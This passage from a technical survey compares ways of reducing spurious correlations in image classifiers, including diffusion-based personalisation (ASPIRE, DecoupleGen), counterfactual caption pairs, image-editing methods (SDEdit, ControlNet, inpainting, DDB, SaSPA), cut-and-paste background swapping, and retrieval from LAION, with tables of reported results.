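3. Have GPT-4 list the objects and the background in each caption, leaving out the class itself, and suggest a contrasting background, such as desert for snow.
4. Remove the listed objects one at a time, using one model to locate the object, another to outline it and a third to fill the hole. Separately, have an editing model change the background. If the classifier gets an edited image wrong, keep the image and record what changed.
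5. Merge similar entries, such as "dog" and "two dogs", and keep the three most frequent for each class. Use Textual Inversion on the corresponding edited images to relearn the vector of the class name, then generate new pictures with it.
6. Add these pictures to the training set and train the classifier again.

After step 5, "dog sled" should stand for a sled without dogs, so the prompt no longer has to exclude them. One weakness is that a classifier may misclassify an edited image because the edit damaged it. Keeping only the most frequent entries partly protects against this.

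*ASPIRE* tests the method on four data sets with nine training methods. In SpuCo Dogs, small dogs are mostly indoors and big dogs outdoors. Hard ImageNet has 15 classes, each with several spurious features, and no training images without them. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for standard training and for Group DRO, which uses group labels to give more weight to groups with high loss. The second row is for training with added pictures from a diffusion-based method by Azizi and colleagues that does not remove the spurious feature.

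| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCo Dogs | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4 | 43.4 | 42.3 | 12.6 |
| Standard, with Azizi and colleagues' method | 71.8 | 36.2 | 39.6 | 10.7 |
| Standard, with ASPIRE | 78.7 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 50.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 75.4 | 65.6 |
| Group DRO, with ASPIRE | 92.8 | 90.1 | 78.7 | 67.4 |

ASPIRE improved worst-group accuracy for all nine training methods on all four data sets. Extra images alone are unlikely to explain this, since adding images that kept the spurious feature lowered worst-group accuracy (second row). But Group DRO, which requires group labels, did much better without any new images than standard training did with ASPIRE. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose but average accuracy fell from 96.9% to 89.6%. The largest gain, on Hard ImageNet, was measured on a new test set of only 750 images.

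Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the data sets, was 71.8% with the full method and 65.8% when the edited images were added to the training set without step 5. Personalised generation therefore added about 6 points, although some of that may come from having more images. Leaving out the background edits lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, and leaving out the object removal lowered it by 1.2.

### DecoupleGen: separate words for object and surroundings

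*Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (Liang, Tureci and colleagues, May 2026) introduces DecoupleGen, which personalises the generator on one training image at a time. It is designed for crowded scenes in which one object usually accompanies another, such as handbags and people. Removing the person from such a photograph with an ordinary editing model can leave the handbag hanging in the air. A plain text-to-image generator avoids this but changes the viewpoint and style.

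DecoupleGen starts from a photograph that contains both objects and an outline, or mask, of each. It learns three new words, one for the handbag, one for the person and one for everything else. Two errors guide the training:

L = E ‖(ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, V_m)) ⊙ M_m‖² + λ · E ‖A(z_t, t, V_m) − M_m‖².

V_m is the new word for region m and M_m is the region's mask. The first term measures the error in the predicted noise inside the mask, so each word has to capture what its region looks like. A is the attention map, which shows where the word affects the picture. The second term penalises attention outside the mask, which keeps the person's appearance out of the word for the background.

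The program then prompts the generator with the ordinary word "handbag" and the learned word for the background. The result should be a handbag in the style and setting of the original photograph, lying somewhere plausible, with nobody holding it. Other prompts replace the person, for example with a dog. The program uses a segmentation model to discard pictures that still show a person or lack a handbag.

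Liang and colleagues tested this on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, for 20 kinds of object that usually appear with a particular companion. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the classifier ranks images that contain the object above those that don't. Feedback Guidance steers generation towards images that are difficult for a trained classifier. The weighted loss counts images of an object without its companion ten times as heavily as other images.

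| Method | Added images | Object without companion | Object with companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0 | 24.1 | 64.8 |
| Weighted loss | 0 | 28.2 | 59.9 |
| Plain text-to-image | 18,000 | 25.0 | 65.3 |
| Inpainting (an editing method) | 18,000 | 25.3 | 64.8 |
| Feedback Guidance | 18,000 | 25.6 | 65.0 |
| DecoupleGen | 18,000 | 27.2 | 65.6 |
| DecoupleGen | 96,000 | 29.5 | 66.4 |

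With equal numbers of images, DecoupleGen raised the score for objects without their companion by two to three times as much as the other generative methods did. The weighted loss scored higher on these objects than DecoupleGen did with 18,000 images, and it needed no generator, but it lost about 5 points on the common images, while DecoupleGen improved both scores. On PASCAL, a smaller collection of scenes, DecoupleGen raised the score for objects without their companion from 57.6 to 64.3, while the weighted loss reached 63.0. On COCO-Stuff, even the best classifier scored less than half as high on objects without their companion as on objects with it.

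The case for personalisation is weaker when each picture shows a single object, as in NICO, which has 60 kinds of object in up to six contexts. DecoupleGen learned one word for the object and one for the context, then replaced the context word with ordinary words. With 229,000 generated images to balance the groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 35.0% to 49.2%, but Feedback Guidance also reached 49.2% without personalisation. Plain text-to-image generation scored 33.5%, although its prompts named the right contexts. Some NICO groups are tiny, so worst-group accuracy is unreliable. When Liang and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 25 validation images, all three kinds of generated images helped about equally.

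DecoupleGen also has characteristic failures. A very small object, such as a remote control, provides too little information for learning the new word, so the generator leaves the object out. Removing one companion object can strengthen the association with another. For example, wine glasses separated from people often remained on dining tables. The generator can also add its own associations, such as a spoon beside a cup when neither the photograph nor the prompt included one.

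### Pairs of captions that differ in one detail

A vision-language model such as CLIP can match a caption to a picture by the general scene and miss the detail that makes the caption wrong. To address this, paired generation uses two captions that differ in one detail and generates a picture for each. The surroundings are the same in both pictures, so the model cannot use them to tell which caption fits.

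*COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023) builds such pairs from the captions of MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs. A language model proposes replacements for each noun in a caption, such as "toy" for "remote" in a caption about a child holding a remote. The program keeps candidate captions that are similar, but not too similar, to the original and chooses the one that reads most naturally.

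Two nearly identical prompts can still produce very different pictures. Le and colleagues therefore used Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the attention maps from the first picture while generating the second, so that the layout stays the same. How long to share the maps depends on the change, since some replacements need a new shape. The program generates 100 pairs with different settings, discards those in which either picture fits its caption poorly, and keeps the pair with the highest value of

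cos(E_T(C′) − E_T(C), E_I(I′) − E_I(I)).

C and I are the original caption and its generated image, C′ and I′ are the altered caption and image, and E_T and E_I are CLIP's text and image encoders. The value is high when the images differ in the same way as the captions.

This left 17,410 pairs from 25,014 captions and 2.45 million candidate pairs. Human annotators chose which of the two captions fitted a picture, and they picked the intended one for 79% of the original pictures and 67% of the altered ones. The shared attention maps probably prevented some of the changes.

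The benefit for training was small. Le and colleagues continued training CLIP on 13,928 captioned pictures. Average accuracy on six classification data sets was 78.9% when all the pictures were real and 79.5% when half came from COCO-Counterfactuals. Using more generated pictures gave no further improvement. Models trained on the two sets matched pictures with captions equally well when the sets were the same size. Leaving out the pairs that annotators had mismatched made almost no difference.

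CF-VLM builds the contrast between captions into the training objective. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CF-VLM*, start from a real photograph I with its caption T. A language model changes one attribute or one cause and effect in the caption, such as "hit the ball" to "missed the ball", and the generator SDXL makes the corresponding picture. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. One is CLIP's usual loss for matching pictures with captions. The other two are

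L_scene = average over k of max(0, S(I_k, T_k) − S(I, T) + 0.25),

L_detail = max(0, max over j of S(I_j, T) − S(I, T) + 0.30),

where S is the similarity between a picture and a text. L_detail compares the original caption with altered pictures I_j that it no longer describes, and penalises the model unless the real photograph scores higher by at least 0.30. L_scene requires the original pair to score higher than each altered pair (I_k, T_k). This is a strange requirement, because an altered caption describes its own picture correctly.

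Both added losses compare a real photograph with generated pictures, so a model could reduce them by giving every generated picture a low score. This shortcut isn't possible in COCO-Counterfactuals, where both pictures are generated. It is unlikely to explain CF-VLM's results, because in CF-VLM's main tests the model chooses which of several captions fits a picture. On ConMe, a test of this kind, a CLIP model scored 54.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 59.1% with CF-VLM. On ARO, which alters attributes and relations, the score rose from 71.2% to 89.4%. Neither test measures worst-group accuracy.

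Zhang and colleagues also compared their generated pairs with real photographs that people had edited in Photoshop to change a colour, an object or a pose. For each kind, they trained a CLIP model on 10,000 altered pairs and the same 10,000 ordinary pairs. The model trained on human edits scored slightly higher, with 59.2% on ConMe and 89.0% on ARO, compared with 58.9% and 88.5% for the one trained on generated pairs, even though Zhang and colleagues had only 2,000 different human edits and resampled them to reach 10,000.

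## Editing existing training images

The human editors in Zhang and colleagues' comparison changed one thing in each photograph and left the rest alone. Image-editing programs are meant to do the same automatically. They can create a rare combination by replacing either the surroundings or the object. For example, a picture of a waterbird on a lake can become one of a waterbird in a forest or a landbird on a lake. Either way, the new picture can keep some of the original data set's viewpoint, light and image quality, which a picture generated from text lacks.

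The difficulty in editing a training image is changing only what you intend to change. Four common editing techniques differ in what information about the original image they pass to the generator.

### SDEdit: adding noise and removing it

SDEdit adds noise to a training picture and then removes it under a new prompt, such as "a waterbird in a forest". A setting called the strength, γ, determines how much of the original survives. If generating a picture from scratch takes T steps, SDEdit joins the process at step t₀ = γT, with the latent

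z = √a · z₀ + √(1 − a) · ε.

Here z₀ is the latent of the original picture, ε is random noise and a is the value of a_t at step t₀. SDEdit returns the picture unchanged when γ is 0 and becomes text-to-image generation when γ is 1, because almost nothing of the original remains. With Stable Diffusion's usual settings, a strength of 0.5 gives the original a weight of about 0.53 and the noise a weight of about 0.85. At a strength of 0.75, the weights are about 0.24 and 0.97.

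Noise hides fine details first and large areas of light and colour last. SDEdit therefore tends to preserve a picture's layout and broad colours while changing its textures and small features. Replacing a background requires the opposite. The lake behind a duck, for example, is a large patch of blue that survives more noise than the markings that identify the duck, so a noise strength high enough to replace the lake may also change the species.

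Yuan and colleagues used a strength of 0.75. Some edits stayed too close to the original at every strength they tried, while others changed the breed of a dog or the structure of a house. *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* (Michaeli and Fried, 2024) shows the same tradeoff with aircraft. A strength of 0.5 changed little, while 0.75 gave more varied pictures but added an engine that the plane should not have.

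SDEdit's results also depend on the generator's training data. When Yuan and colleagues applied it to microscope images of tissue and cells, the results were unrealistic. Edited photographs of wheat fields sometimes showed other plants, probably because the pictures of wheat in Stable Diffusion's training data show it from other angles.

### ControlNet: keeping the outlines

ControlNet is an extra network that steers a diffusion model with a spatial guide, such as a line drawing. Editing a training picture starts with an edge detector, which draws lines where brightness changes sharply. The diffusion model then starts from pure noise and produces a picture that fits both the lines and the prompt. The new picture keeps the shapes, poses and positions of the original, but colours, textures and lighting can change.

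ControlNet guided by an edge map suits edits that leave the outlines alone. On CelebA, where the edit changes hair colour, Yuan and colleagues found that it reduced reliance on gender more than the other two techniques they compared, SDEdit and InstructPix2Pix. It is less suited to changing backgrounds. If the edit moves a bird from water to a forest, the edge detector traces the reeds and waves as well as the bird, and the generator has to turn those lines into something that belongs in a forest.

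ControlNet can also fail to preserve an image's class when colour defines it. Michaeli and Fried compared prompts alone with prompts plus edges for classifying closely related types. Adding the edges raised validation accuracy on aircraft from 83.3% to 85.7%, but accuracy on bird species fell slightly, from 82.1% to 81.8%. Edges capture the differences in shape that mainly distinguish aircraft, but not the differences in colour that mainly distinguish many bird species.

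### InstructPix2Pix: following an instruction

InstructPix2Pix edits a picture according to a written instruction, such as "put the bird in a forest". It is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on examples that each consisted of a picture, an instruction and the edited picture. A language model wrote the instructions and captions, and Prompt-to-Prompt, the method behind COCO-Counterfactuals, generated the picture pairs.

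The program applies classifier-free guidance twice, once for the original picture I and once for the instruction c:

ε̂ = ε(z_t, ∅, ∅) + w_I · [ε(z_t, I, ∅) − ε(z_t, ∅, ∅)] + w_c · [ε(z_t, I, c) − ε(z_t, I, ∅)].

A larger w_I keeps the result closer to the original, and a larger w_c makes it follow the instruction more closely. Ideally, the edit changes only what the instruction concerns, but the model learns what that is from its training examples, and it may leave the picture nearly unchanged or alter the bird as well.

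Yuan and colleagues suspect that those training examples are too narrow for general use. They trained classifiers on one visual style (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the other three. With a ResNet-50, standard training averaged 62.0% accuracy. Adding InstructPix2Pix edits raised this to 66.8%, ControlNet edits to 74.5% and SDEdit edits to 76.4%. Adding images generated from text alone raised it most, to 83.7%, so starting from a source image seems to have hurt accuracy. This may not apply to replacing backgrounds, which should leave the object unchanged, because turning a photograph into a sketch alters every part of it.

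### Inpainting: regenerating a masked region

Inpainting lets the user specify which part to leave alone. A mask M has the value 1 where the program should generate something new and 0 everywhere else. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, in *DDB*, write the noisy latent as

z_t = (1 − M) ⊙ z₀ + M ⊙ (√a_t · z₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε),

where ⊙ means multiplying point by point. Only the masked region receives noise. The network sees the intact surroundings at every step and fills the gap to match them. With the mask over the background, the bird stays as it was, and with the mask over the bird, the background does.

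Most failures come from the mask. If it misses a bird's legs, the old legs remain under the new bird. In Stable Diffusion, each point of the latent covers 8 by 8 pixels, so the mask's boundary cannot follow a thin leg or beak exactly. The generator may also draw the wrong thing in the masked area, such as a second bird where there should be only forest.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much a good mask helps. They edited ImageNet-9 training images with prompts that randomly combined the nine classes with 40 settings, such as "in front of a reef" and "on a house roof". For inpainting, they used the data set's masks, which show exactly where each object is. The table gives accuracy in percent.

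| Training | Ordinary pictures | Background from same class | Background from random class | Bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.06 | 83.58 | 71.85 | 11.73 |
| With SDEdit | 95.06 | 85.80 | 77.65 | 8.15 |
| With masked inpainting | 96.05 | 87.16 | 80.62 | 6.54 |

Inpainting had the smallest bias gap and the highest accuracy on all three kinds of picture, so it did not reduce the gap by lowering accuracy. But its lead over SDEdit is small. On random backgrounds, the lead is 24 of 810 test pictures.

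SDEdit's gain is less certain than the table suggests. In Yuan and colleagues' main comparison on ImageNet-9, it left accuracy on random backgrounds practically unchanged (73.3%, against 73.5% for standard training). The bias gap narrowed from 12.5 to 9.6 points only because accuracy on same-class backgrounds fell by 3 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, from 95.2% to 91.9%. SDEdit may have altered some of the objects along with their backgrounds, which would explain both losses.

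### DDB: replacing the object and keeping the background

Diffusion Driven Balancing (DDB) inpaints the object and leaves the background unchanged. It only requires locating the part of the image that defines the class, so nobody has to describe the background or even know that it is the spurious feature.

DDB first uses Textual Inversion to learn a new word for each class from 20 to 40 pictures of that class's rare group, with a prompt of the form "A photo of a [new word] bird". Yazdan Parast and colleagues find these pictures either through group labels in the validation set or by taking training pictures on which a standard classifier has a high loss.

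DDB next selects the pictures with the lowest loss in each class for editing, on the assumption that they show the usual combination. This worked well for landbirds, since 1,292 of the 1,300 chosen pictures had land backgrounds. For waterbirds, it selected practically the whole class, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Replacing those birds produces landbirds on land, which are already common in the training set.

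The segmentation model LangSAM then finds the object from a text prompt such as "bird", and Stable Diffusion inpaints that region using the word for the other class. On CelebA the mask covers the hair, so a dark-haired man becomes blond. These edits can also break associations that nobody has identified. For example, the new blond hair often keeps the short, straight style of the original, whereas most blond hair in the data set is long.

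LangSAM has trouble masking hair, and some of the people are bald or wear hats. In an earlier version of Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar's *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (2025), several masks for blond women cover the face as well as the hair, so the generator draws a new face. The new face is still a woman's because the examples for the new word "non-blond" were all women, and the picture therefore stays in the intended group. Learning the word from a rare group thus protects against some mask errors.

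### How DDB discards failed edits

DDB checks each new picture x′ with the original, biased classifier. In the first test, it discards x′ if the classifier's probability for the old class is at least as high as the average for training pictures of that class, because the edit probably changed too little.

The second test measures how much the new object contributes to the score f for the new class. It uses a technique called integrated gradients, which follows a straight path from the original picture x to the edited one and adds up the effect of each pixel k along the way:

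ρ = Σ over k in the mask of (x′_k − x_k) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x + α(x′ − x))/∂x_k dα.

These contributions, summed over the whole picture, equal the total change in f. DDB keeps only pictures for which ρ exceeds a chosen threshold. This removes pictures in which the old object is gone but nothing recognisable has replaced it.

On Waterbirds, the two tests removed 924 of 2,412 edited pictures. On MetaShift, they removed 299 of the 400 pictures in which a cat was supposed to replace a dog, mostly because the dog in the original was tiny or missing. Pruning improved the results on all three data sets, though it could also discard the pictures most useful for training, because a classifier that relies on the background may label a well-edited waterbird in a forest as a landbird.

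Finally, DDB continues training the classifier on the original and edited pictures together, with a separate loss for each set of edits:

L = L_original + λ₁ · L_edited,1 + λ₂ · L_edited,2.

For Waterbirds the two weights are 6 and 10, so the edited pictures have far more influence than the originals.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets. DFR here uses real images in balanced groups, so it needs group labels. Decompose-and-Compose (DaC) splits training images into the region that a standard classifier relies on and the rest, then combines parts of different images. It doesn't use a generator.

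| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.6 (90.2) | 42.2 (96.0) | 67.0 (73.9) |
| DFR | 92.9 (93.3) | 88.3 (91.3) | 72.8 (77.5) |
| DaC | 92.3 (95.3) | 81.9 (91.4) | 78.3 (79.3) |
| DDB without pruning | 91.3 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| DDB | 93.0 (93.6) | 85.8 (87.3) | 81.2 (81.3) |

DDB leads most clearly on MetaShift. On Waterbirds the three methods perform about equally, and DaC, which recombines real images, comes within a point of DDB. On CelebA, DFR does better on the worst group and loses less average accuracy.

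DDB's Waterbirds score is also sensitive to the number of pictures it learns the new words from. It reached 93.0% with 30 pictures, but 89.9% with 20 and 90.3% with 40. Without Textual Inversion it scored 88.9%. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report that the 93.0% varies by only 0.1 points, but they repeated just the final training, with the same edited pictures. They also tuned the settings for worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, so DDB avoids group labels only in the training set.

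### SaSPA: keeping only the outlines of the object

Michaeli and Fried argue that editing methods such as SDEdit stay too close to the source picture. Their method, SaSPA (Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation), keeps only the source picture's edges. GPT-4 writes 100 prompts for a broad category such as "airplane", varying the setting, weather and time of day, and the program adds the exact type to each. ControlNet then generates two new pictures for each training picture. The full method also uses BLIP-Diffusion to condition generation on a second photograph of the same type, to help reproduce its colours and surface details. They left this step out for aircraft, where it lowered accuracy.

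SaSPA was tested on a biased set of photographs assembled by Dunlap and colleagues. The task is to tell a type of Boeing airliner from a similar Airbus. In the 409 training pictures, planes of both types appear in the sky, but on the ground every Airbus is on a road and every Boeing is on grass. The test set has 155 pictures with the opposite pairings (out-of-domain) and 552 with pairings that occur in training (in-domain). Real Guidance is SDEdit at a strength of 0.15, and ALIA here uses a strength of about 0.5. The table gives accuracy in percent.

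| Added pictures | Out-of-domain | In-domain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary augmentation only) | 10.2 | 88.2 | 71.0 |
| Real Guidance | 17.7 | 86.9 | 71.7 |
| ALIA | 25.1 | 84.9 | 71.8 |
| SaSPA | 41.5 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The more a method changed the pictures, the higher its out-of-domain accuracy and the lower its in-domain accuracy. SaSPA classified about 25 more out-of-domain pictures correctly than ALIA did, and about 17 fewer in-domain pictures. Some in-domain loss is expected when a classifier relies less on a clue that is usually right. But much of the bias remains. Guessing between the two types would be right half the time, so at 41.5% out-of-domain accuracy, the classifier's predictions still match the background more often than the plane.

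One likely reason is that SaSPA does not specifically add the missing pairs, Boeings on roads and Airbuses on grass. Instead, it weakens the link between plane and background by using the same prompts for both types. Its check for wrongly drawn planes also has no effect in this test, because it discards a picture if the right type is not among a trained classifier's top ten guesses, and there are only two types.

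### Cutting and pasting

Placing a real object on another background does not require a diffusion model. The idea goes back at least to two papers from 2021. In Sauer and Geiger's *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, separate generators produce the outline m of an object, its surface f and a background b, and a fixed formula combines them:

x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b.

Each part can come from a different class. For example, one image can combine a cat's outline, an elephant's surface and an ocean background, but every part is still a generated image.

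In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg used object masks to make two new versions of each real photograph. One keeps the object and replaces its surroundings, and training raises the model's probability for the correct class. The other removes the object and fills the gap, and training lowers the probability for that class, since a lake without a duck should not be classified as a waterbird.

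AutoBackSwap, which Roder and Schweighofer introduced in June 2026, needs far fewer masks. One annotator divided each of 287 Waterbirds pictures into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and marked the squares that contained part of the bird, which took a little over four hours. A small network learns from these marked pictures to find the birds in the whole training set.

The program then separates each picture into a bird and a background. It cuts out the bird with a strict threshold, so that little of the old background comes along, and erases the bird from the background with a looser one, so that no part of it remains. AOT-GAN, an older type of generative network, fills the hole left by the bird. During training, the program repeatedly picks a bird, resizes, rotates and shifts it, and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

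Because the choice of background does not depend on the bird, the background no longer predicts the label. The classifier also trains only on composites, so it cannot use traces of editing to tell rare combinations from common ones.

### Training without any rare combinations

Roder and Schweighofer ran each method twice on Waterbirds, once with the full training set and once without the two rare groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT).

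| Method | ResNet-50, all groups | ResNet-50, no rare groups | ViT, all groups | ViT, no rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 33.4 | 63.1 | 21.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 | 80.7 | 20.4 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 | 87.7 | 20.9 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 45.5 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.8 |

Group DRO and DFR cannot reweight or balance the rare groups when those groups contain no images. AutoBackSwap loses only about a point because it builds the rare groups from birds and backgrounds in the common groups. The vision transformer figures are a less reliable comparison because Roder and Schweighofer did not retune the methods for that model.

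The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered little. Filling the gap with the average colour of the remaining background lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. The masks mattered more. Marking every square containing even one pixel of the bird did little harm, but marking only squares that the bird filled completely lowered accuracy sharply. Masks that are too small leave parts of the bird in the background, where they may end up next to a bird of the other class.

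Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test for AutoBackSwap because the method repeats the process that produced the test set, pasting birds onto backgrounds. This probably helps explain why exact background swaps did so much better than a generative model's edits in Alavi's experiments on Waterbirds.

Roder and Schweighofer also used two other data sets of generated images. On Spawrious, which shows four breeds of dog in six landscapes, AutoBackSwap had the best worst-group accuracy of the trained methods in four of six versions of the task. In the easiest version it did no better than standard training (88.9% against 89.1%). CLIP, which was not trained on the data set, beat all the trained methods in three versions. On a new data set of vehicles, in which the test reverses the pairing of vehicles and settings, standard training scored 9.5% on the worst group and AutoBackSwap scored 87.2%.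 Replacing the small network's masks with exact ones raised this to 90.1%.

*ForAug* (2025) applies the same kind of recombination to real photographs from ImageNet, using pretrained models to separate objects from their backgrounds. Vision transformers trained on the recombined images relied less on the background and were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

A pasted object may not fit its new surroundings. For example, a bird may hang in the air, or a car may be larger than the house behind it. Roder and Schweighofer saw no drop in average accuracy from this, but they advise checking the composites before using the method where errors are dangerous. Pasting is also limited to breaking correlations between an object and its background. It cannot break the link between hair colour and gender in CelebA, because both belong to the person in the foreground. Breaking that link requires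 editing the object itself, as DDB does by replacing the hair.

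## Retrieving real images from web corpora

AutoBackSwap places a bird against a new background, such as a forest. Retrieval means searching the billions of pictures on the web for a real photograph of a bird in a forest. The light, the shadows and the bird's feet are then correct without a generator or mask. The difficulty is finding such photographs and knowing what they show.

### LAION-5B and LAION-2B

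Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B, the largest public collection of captioned images at the time, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They selected images with alt-text, the description that a page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture, and dropped those with captions of fewer than five characters or files smaller than 5 kilobytes. They then used CLIP to measure the similarity between each image and its caption, and discarded English pairs scoring below 0.28 and other pairs scoring below 0.26. The CLIP filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion.

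LAION-2B is the English part of LAION-5B, with 2.32 billion image-text pairs. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B and subsets of it, so searching LAION-2B covers much the same images as the generator's training data.

Both collections are lists of links and contain no image files. Each entry gives an image's web address, caption, size and CLIP similarity, along with scores for pornographic content and watermarks. Users have to download the images from the original websites, and some are no longer there. The captions are often strings of keywords or product names. When Schuhmann and colleagues searched for "A dog rolling in the snow at sunset", the first result was captioned "sun snow dog".

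### From a query to a labelled picture

A search for counterfactual training images can proceed as follows:

1. Write queries that pair a class with a context it rarely has in the training set, such as "a photo of a duck in a forest".
2. Turn each query into a vector with CLIP's text encoder.
3. Use a search index to find the entries whose vectors are most similar to the query's.
4. Download the pictures.
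5. Remove copies of test images.
6. Discard pictures that match their class or context poorly.
7. Label each remaining picture with the class named in its query.

Comparing a query with two billion vectors one by one would be slow, so the index in step 3 finds only approximate nearest neighbours. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) used a ready-made index of LAION-2B's images and built their own for its captions. The caption index sorts the vectors into 131,072 clusters, averaging about 18,000 vectors each, and compresses each vector of 768 numbers into 256 bytes. A search covers only the clusters closest to the query, so it can miss a good match in another cluster.

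Step 5 is necessary because pictures from well-known test sets also circulate on the web, and training on them would inflate a classifier's test score. Geng and colleagues removed the copies of test images. In a further check, they also removed copies of the benchmarks' training images, which made up 1.9% of the retrieved pictures on average, and the results hardly changed. Yuan and colleagues looked for copies by comparing ResNet-50 features of the retrieved and test pictures. Between 0.07% and 1.19% of pairs had a similarity above 0.9, about the same as for generated pictures, and they found no duplicates when they inspected the most similar pairs.

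### Searching by caption or by similarity

Geng and colleagues describe two ways to collect images of a given set of classes. Let D be the collection of pairs (x_i, t_i), where x_i is an image and t_i is its caption, and let C be the set of class names.

Caption substring matching takes every image whose caption contains a class name:

R = {(x_i, c) : (x_i, t_i) ∈ D, c ∈ C, c is a substring of t_i}.

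The matching class name c becomes the label.

Semantic nearest-neighbour search uses CLIP similarity instead. Templates such as "a photo of a …" turn each class name c into a set of queries Q_c. For each query q, the program collects

S_q = {the k pairs with the highest CLIP(x_i, q)} ∪ {the k pairs with the highest CLIP(t_i, q)}.

The first set contains images that resemble the query, and the second contains images whose captions resemble it. Every image in S_q gets the label c, and the retrieved set is the union of S_q over all queries and classes. Geng and colleagues set k to 500 for ImageNet and 2,000 for the other tasks, aiming for roughly 10,000 images per class.

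They chose between the procedures by accuracy on validation images. Substring matching did better for types of aircraft and species of flower, and semantic search for ImageNet, textures and cars. Substring matching suits things that people name in captions, such as a fire lily, but few people would caption a picture "lined texture". Cars have definite names too, but the car data set's class names include the body style and model year, which captions rarely repeat word for word.

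Geng and colleagues searched for classes without specifying contexts, but a counterfactual search has to match both. With substring matching, the caption would have to contain, for example, both "mallard" and "forest". Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and *Towards reporting bias in visual-language datasets* (2023) tries to correct this by adding the missing objects and attributes. These omissions may matter less for unusual settings, since people are presumably more likely to mention a forest behind a duck than a lake. Semantic search can find a duck in a forest even if the caption mentions only the duck, but only if CLIP recognises the forest.

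### Wrong labels and uneven numbers

In both procedures the labels come from text or from CLIP, and nobody checks that the picture shows the class. A caption that mentions a Boeing 747 may belong to a photograph of its cabin or a toy. Taken literally, the substring rule would also match "cat" in "caterpillar". When a caption names two classes, Geng and colleagues add the image once under each label, so one copy is mislabeled if only one class is visible.

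Semantic search has a different weakness, which is worst for rare combinations. It returns the k nearest entries even when they match the query poorly. If a collection held 50 pictures of ducks in forests and k were 500, at least 450 of the results would show something else. Many would probably be images of ducks on water, which have the right label but repeat the correlation the search was meant to break.

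The number of retrieved images also varies greatly between classes. Geng and colleagues kept at most 10,000 per class, which reduces the common classes but cannot add images to the rare ones. To break a spurious correlation, the limit should apply to each combination of class and context, because 10,000 retrieved images of waterbirds would otherwise mostly show them on water.

A shortage in one group increases the number of images needed in another. If a search found only 500 of the 1,001 new images of waterbirds on land needed to balance the backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset, 34% of all waterbirds would be on land. Matching that split among landbirds without discarding any original images would require 6,466 new images of landbirds on water, which are also hard to find, instead of 3,314.

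### The coverage limit

Geng and colleagues searched all of LAION-2B for captions naming one of the aircraft types in a standard data set. After filtering, they had 139,000 images, or about 6 for every 100,000 image-caption pairs searched. The filter kept the best 30% for each type, so the search must have found at least 460,000 images, but many of those presumably showed something else. A generator can always produce more images, though they may add little that is new.

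Aircraft are a popular subject for photographers, and this search did not restrict the setting. The data set has 100 types, so the average is about 1,400 images per type. If one in a hundred showed the aircraft in the unusual setting that a training set lacks, about 14 per type would remain.

More generally, in a collection of N images, the expected number with label y and spurious feature s is

N · P(y) · P(s | y).

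When a training set samples the same world as the web, a group with a small P(s | y) has few images in both. Retrieval therefore yields the fewest images for the groups where they are most needed. Geng and colleagues suggest that generators could be most useful for these groups, by making combinations that are rare or absent in the generators' own training data.

Retrieval is less limited when the correlation comes from how the training set was assembled. In one MetaShift task, all the training images of cats include beds or sofas, but the web has plenty of pictures of cats elsewhere. Blond men are rare in CelebA, but a collection thousands of times larger should include many more. Pictures of waterbirds deep in bamboo forests, by contrast, are rare on the web too.

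Some subjects are scarce on the web whatever their background. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) write that LAION-5B covers everyday scenes well but may not suit medical or satellite images. They also expect CLIP to represent such images less well, so a search may miss relevant images that do exist.

### Searches that found no match

Yuan and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion can produce combinations that a search of LAION-5B cannot find. They used a public search engine that ranks images by CLIP similarity. Two of their queries were fanciful (a corgi wearing a hat underwater and a peacock frying bacon), and two were ordinary ("A cup in the amazon forest" and "A clock in the rain"). Stable Diffusion generated all four combinations. The searches found none of them, although LAION-5B had pictures of the individual things.

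Yuan and colleagues caution that a search can fail even when the collection contains a matching picture. The collection is too large to check completely, and small changes in a query's wording sometimes produced very different results. They tried several versions of each query to be more confident that a picture was missing.

The search for "a clock in the rain" seems more likely to have failed because of the search method than because the collection has no such picture. Many towns have public clocks, and it would be surprising if none of the 5.85 billion pictures showed one in wet weather. Searches can also find unusual combinations. Schuhmann and colleagues searched for "An armchair that looks like an apple", and the first result was a picture captioned "Green Apple Chair". Researchers picked these individual examples as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such searches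 fail.

### When CLIP returns the usual context

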